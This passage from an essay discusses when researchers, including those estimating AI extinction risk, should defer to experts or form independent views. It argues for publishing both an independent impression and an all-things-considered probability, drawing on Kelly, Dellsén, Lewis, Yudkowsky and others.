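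So if the flaw Lena found is real, Kelly would let her stay closer to 4% than Elga would. But a student who had misunderstood the proof would feel just as sure. Kelly accepts this but denies that it makes good and bad reasoning equally justified. He may well be right, but Lena can't tell from how sure she feels whether she has reasoned well, so she can't follow advice that depends on it. She can at least try to answer Elga's question about how often students in her position are right.

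Kelly is more helpful on how Lena should count the opinions against her. He quotes the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who noticed that almost everyone of his generation who trained at Oxford accepted the distinction between analytic and synthetic truths, while most of those who trained at Harvard rejected it. Each group had largely learned its opinion from its teachers, so the agreement of a hundred Oxford philosophers didn't count as a hundred independent judgments. If Lena's specialists all learned the proof on the same course, their agreement should trouble her less than the separate rejections should trouble the mathematician.

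In *Living in an Inadequate World*, a chapter of *Inadequate Equilibria*, Yudkowsky (2017) criticizes modesty for a different reason. Experts often work under bad incentives, so a whole institution can be wrong about something that an outsider can see. He thinks modest people defer to doctors to avoid being arrogant, when they should ask how reliable medicine is on the particular point. He recommends deciding case by case, betting real money and learning from the results. He once bet $25 that physicists wouldn't find the Higgs boson, lost, and became more willing to believe them about dark matter.

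Yudkowsky's advice to Lena would still be close to Lewis's. He thinks a careful amateur can often pick the right side in an existing dispute between experts, but that contributing something original is much harder. He compares picking a side to guessing which of four runners will win a 50-kilometre race, and making an original contribution to winning the race yourself. He expects most people to improve substantially on their civilisation's knowledge at most twice in a lifetime, after years of work, so a first-year student's discovery probably isn't one of those times. If some specialists had already criticized the proof on the same grounds, she would only be picking a side, which Yudkowsky would encourage. Lewis is more doubtful about picking sides too. The best contrarians he has observed do better than chance, but most of their bold guesses are still wrong.

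Yudkowsky's method of betting and checking works well when the result arrives soon, as it did when he ordered a stronger dandruff shampoo from abroad after his dermatologist's treatment had failed. The method is least useful for judging the risk of extinction from AI, because nobody will see the result in time to learn from it.

### Why outsiders need experts to think for themselves

Other people will rely on what a researcher reports, so her accuracy isn't the only thing that matters. Dellsén argues in *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy* that experts should weigh the evidence for themselves, even when each of them would be right more often by deferring. Outsiders treat agreement among experts as evidence of truth, and it is much better evidence if each expert could have disagreed.

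Suppose a senior researcher is right about 80% of yes-or-no questions and four junior researchers are each right about 70%, with unrelated mistakes. The juniors can either adopt the senior researcher's answers or work out their own.

| | Juniors defer | Everyone judges alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How often each junior is right | 80% | 70% |
| How often the majority of the five is right | 80% | 86% |
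| Chance that a claim is true if all five accept it (starting from even odds) | 80% | 99% |

Each junior loses ten percentage points of accuracy by forming an independent view instead of deferring, while an outsider who follows the majority gains six. The outsider also learns something when the vote splits, which it never would if the juniors deferred.

Wright, in *The Value of Independence between Experts*, also values independence but rejects Dellsén's proof of its value. Independence alone doesn't make a group reliable. If five independent people are each right 40% of the time, their majority is right only 32% of the time. Wright thinks independence helps because it brings more varied criticism, which makes a mistaken consensus less likely. If so, having a different perspective matters as well as deciding alone. Lena may contribute more if she came to AI from economics or biology than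 if she is the tenth student to read the same papers in the same way.

One objection is that Dellsén asks individuals to hold worse beliefs for other people's benefit. In *We Owe It to Others to Think for Ourselves*, he rejects two arguments that thinking for oneself is good for the thinker, and defends it instead by its benefit to the group. Matheson (2022), in *Why Think for Yourself?*, points out that anyone who takes a question seriously should apparently use the best available way to answer it, which is typically not thinking for oneself. A junior researcher who is wrong 30% of the time instead of 20% might choose the wrong career or give a minister bad advice.

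This is a strong objection to making juniors believe their own answers, but outsiders only need to know what those answers are. A junior can work out an answer, report it, and still believe the senior researcher's answer instead.

### How the AI safety field has argued about deference

Lewis complained in 2017 that effective altruists were overconfident towards outside experts but almost obedient towards a few "thought leaders" of their own. In 2022 Ben Garfinkel, who works on AI governance, argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that people were giving too much weight to Yudkowsky's very high estimates of AI risk, because Yudkowsky had a mixed record on dramatic technologies. When he was young, Yudkowsky had expected nanotechnology to cause human extinction soon, and had thought his own small team had a substantial chance of building AGI by 2010. Garfinkel also thought Yudkowsky had been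 too sure that AI would advance in one sudden leap within a single project.

Some critics replied that Garfinkel had picked out the failures and given Yudkowsky too little credit for warning about AI long before most researchers took the danger seriously. Others thought it unfair to count forecasts that Yudkowsky had made at around twenty and since disowned. These are reasonable objections to Garfinkel's sample, though he had said he was concentrating on the negative side. Others replied that people should judge Yudkowsky's arguments and ignore his record. That is good advice for readers with time to examine the arguments, but Garfinkel was writing about people who defer, and they have little except the record to go on. The same check of past forecasts applies to a sceptic who has repeatedly announced that AI progress was about to stall.

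Nanda wrote in 2022 about how he formed his own views on AI safety. He had found it stressful to feel that he needed them before he could properly work on the subject. He came to think that people can reasonably defer when deciding whether to enter the field, and that their own views are useful mainly for doing good research. This fits the distinction between working out a verdict and believing it, since he wasn't recommending independent thought as the best way to get an accurate probability.

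In 2021, Karnofsky proposed a compromise he calls a minimal-trust investigation. The investigator picks one question and works it out while taking as little as possible on anyone's word. When Karnofsky studied whether mosquito nets save lives, he went back to the underlying trials. He has done only a few of these investigations because they take so long, but he values them partly because they taught him whom to trust on other questions. Lena could do the same with her one proof. Even if the flaw turned out to be harmless, she would learn which specialists had an answer ready and which had never noticed the assumption.

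### Reporting two numbers

Suppose A's independent impression is that the risk is 5%, and B's is 25%. Each gives the other's view half the weight, and both announce 15%. A third person sees two experts who seem to agree, though their independent impressions differ by a factor of five and neither has an argument that leads to 15%.

If Carla adopts 15%, she has the right average but doesn't know that the experts disagree. She will make a bigger mistake if she treats the two announcements as separate findings. Suppose everyone started at 5%, A found nothing to change that, and B found evidence that raised it to 25%. Someone who knew both impressions would say 25%. Carla thinks A and B each found separate evidence that raises 5% to 15%, so she combines the two and gets 37%.

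Averaging people's views can also go wrong when only some of them defer. In Lewis's example, Adam is 80% sure that a tree is an oak and Beatrice is 40% sure. Beatrice moves to 60% after hearing Adam's view, but Adam stays at 80%. Charlie's own impression is 40%. If he averages 80%, 60% and 40%, he gets 60% instead of 53%, the average of the three initial impressions, because he has counted Adam's view one and a half times.

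Errors can last a long time when people defer to each other. A comment on *In defence of epistemic modesty* describes a simulation in which people take turns guessing a cow's weight, and each mixes their own observation with the average of the guesses so far. The more weight they give to the average, the more slowly the crowd approaches the truth. If everyone gives the average 90% of the weight, about half of the first person's error remains after a thousand guesses, compared with a thousandth if nobody defers.

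The remedy is to give both numbers. A would say, "My own impression is 5%, but after hearing B I believe 15%." Lewis thinks the impression is usually more helpful to publish, because others can combine it with their own, and that the all-things-considered belief is mostly for private use. For AI risk it seems better to publish both, because a colleague combining several people's evidence needs the impression, while a minister consulting only one adviser needs the belief. Hinton has already given two figures in this way.

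Another comment on *In defence of epistemic modesty* suggests an intermediate figure for what someone believes after allowing for errors in their own model but before counting anyone else's opinion. A researcher might multiply the probabilities of several premises and get 5%, then raise it to 8% before asking a colleague because she suspects she has overlooked some routes to catastrophe. Unless she labels these figures, a listener can't tell which one she means by "my own view".

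Probability estimates also don't include the reasons behind them. Lewis repeats an example from the computer scientist Hal Finney, in which two people each see one of two tossed coins. Both coins have landed heads, so each person says there is a 50% chance that both are heads. The average is 50%, but once they hear each other's estimates, each can be certain of two heads, because anyone who had seen tails would have said 0%. If A and B explained their reasons, they might likewise find that their combined evidence supports a probability below 5% or above 25%.

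The main practical difficulty is isolating an impression. One commenter on *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* says that the two kinds of estimate "bleed into each other over time". Someone who has spent three years among people who say 10% can't know what they would have concluded alone. Another commenter describes "anti-deference", in which people move away from a view because of who holds it. A safety researcher might hear the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus say that deep learning can't lead to AGI, and become more confident that AGI is near. A sceptic might hear Yudkowsky predict disaster and feel reassured. Both may think they are being independent, even though they are reacting to someone else's opinion.

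### Believing one number and working on another

By keeping two numbers, Lena avoids having to choose between modesty and curiosity. If a minister asks her how likely a catastrophe is, she should say about 9%. In her own research, she can assume the flaw is real and spend three months working out what follows from it. Lewis quotes the economist Scott Sumner, who compares himself to a "worker ant" and tries to reach his own conclusions about the economy because the profession needs people to do so. But Sumner says that if he were dictator, he would implement the consensus policy rather than his own.

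If 20 researchers each pursue a different suspected flaw, and each flaw has an independent 10% chance of being real, there is an 88% chance that at least one of them is. The field should therefore want all 20 to pursue their ideas, even though each researcher should think their own idea is probably wrong.

The all-things-considered belief also matters when someone chooses what to work on. Whether Lena should spend three months on the proof depends on how likely the flaw is to be real, and for that she should use her all-things-considered 10%, not the near-certainty of her independent view. Her independent view is most useful once she has started the project and has to decide which step to work on next.

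People should also use the all-things-considered figure for actions that are hard to undo or that put others at risk. An engineer whose impression is 0.1% shouldn't remove a safety check that most of her colleagues consider necessary, and one whose impression is 60% shouldn't sabotage a product launch. Each would probably be imposing a mistake on everyone else.

Lewis recognises that many people may be unable to live this way. Spending years on an idea that one expects to fail is discouraging, and he suspects that some of the best researchers need to be overconfident. If he is right, a funder should give less weight to such a researcher's probabilities than to their proposals.

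### What independence costs

Forming an independent view takes a lot of time. The median sceptic in the adversarial collaboration spent 80 hours on the question. If all 2,778 people who answered the 2023 ESPAI did the same, it would take over a hundred years of full-time work in total. Most of them would probably do more good by examining one premise they know something about. A specialist in training methods, for example, could study whether current training gives systems lasting goals, and defer to others about how governments would respond.

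A little study can also raise people's confidence faster than their accuracy. Lewis gives the example of someone who spends months reading about macroeconomics and then confidently joins one of its schools, although career economists still disagree. Similarly, someone who spends a month reading only alarming essays about AI, or only sceptical ones, could become much surer without becoming more accurate.

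In a field that admires independent thinkers, some people will claim more independence than they have, as some respondents to the 2022 deference survey may have done. Advice to form one's own view could make this worse by making deference embarrassing. Clarke's post includes a model answer for people without views of their own: "I don't have independent views and I honestly don't know who to defer to." If more people said this, Carla would have fewer numbers to combine, but she would be less likely to count the same opinion twice.
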